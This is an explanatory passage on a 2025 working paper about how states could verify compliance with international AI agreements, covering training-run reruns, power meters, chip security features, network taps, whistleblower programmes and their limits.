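Auditors and assessors still depend on records that the company keeps, while technical verification tries to get evidence from the hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could use technical verification to check each other's compliance with rules on AI. It assumes that a state may be determined to cheat, which makes the problem harder than auditing a company that mostly cooperates. It considers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. The working paper is based on existing research and 18 interviews with experts, and had not been formally peer reviewed when it was released.

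A full verification system would have to prove that the developer has described its training runs and outputs accurately, and that its models, data and code have the properties the rules require, such as a score below some limit on a dangerous task. It would also have to prove that the declared work accounts for everything the chips in known data centres are doing, and that the developer has no hidden data centres.

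Outsiders can check a declared training run by repeating part of it. The developer hands over its code and data, along with copies of the model saved at regular points during the run. The verifier picks random stretches between one saved copy and the next, reruns them on a small cluster that both sides trust, and checks whether each produces the same model. If there are 1,000 stretches, repeating 30 of them takes about 3% of the run's compute. If 5% of the stretches are false, she has a 79% chance of catching at least one. A false stretch should fail to match however convincing its description is, which is an advantage over reading project descriptions.

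Reruns can only test work that the developer has declared, so the verifier also needs to know whether anything else is running. Power meters can help show this. In the earlier example of one quarter reported three ways, the developer's main run used 24,000 chips, which would draw about 35 megawatts at Epoch AI's figure for an H100. If the meters show that much power but the declared jobs should draw only 30 megawatts, something else is probably using the rest.

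The meters would not have shown that developer's pause, though, because the developer moved the chips to other experiments, where they would have drawn about as much power. The verifier would have had to rerun samples of the declared experiments to confirm that the main run had stopped.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches, or layers, for verifying compliance. They think each could eventually be enough by itself if fully developed, and that several together would make up for each other's weaknesses.

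| Layer | What it relies on | How ready it was in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips that keep a trustworthy record of what they ran | Some versions were common, but hard security problems remained and insecure chips might need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Possible to add to existing chips, but the strongest versions needed new hardware |
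| Power meters and other sensors | Readings that show whether the declared work accounts for all the compute | Possible to add to existing data centres, but with unsolved technical problems and a need for trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who know about a violation | Ready |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Simple, and inspectors had used them elsewhere |
| Intelligence agencies | Spying | In use already, but hard for anyone else to verify |

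The technical layers were the least ready. Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around them until researchers had made substantial progress. For example, a rerun won't always match the original, even when the developer is honest, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The verifier has to allow for small differences without giving a dishonest developer room to cheat. She also needs tests to detect code and data designed to pass a partial rerun, and a reliable way to predict how much power a given job should use.

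A tap that can read the traffic between chips could also help someone steal the model, so Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet the equipment and want it to analyse the data without revealing it. A company that is nervous about publishing its quarterly compute shares will be reluctant to install such a tap.

Whistleblower programmes are much cheaper, and they work better when more people have to keep the secret. Suppose each person who knows about a faked pause has a 3% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is 78% if 50 engineers know, but only 14% if five do. Stopping or restarting a run on tens of thousands of chips probably involves dozens of people, so faking a pause would be risky. Relabelling a research project as safety work might involve only two or three, so it would be less likely to be reported.

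The technology wouldn't settle that kind of question either, even if every layer worked perfectly and the verifier could prove which code ran on every chip, for how long and on what data. She would know exactly how much compute was used by the models that grade other models' answers, and which training runs had used their scores, but she would still have to decide whether to count those models as safety research.
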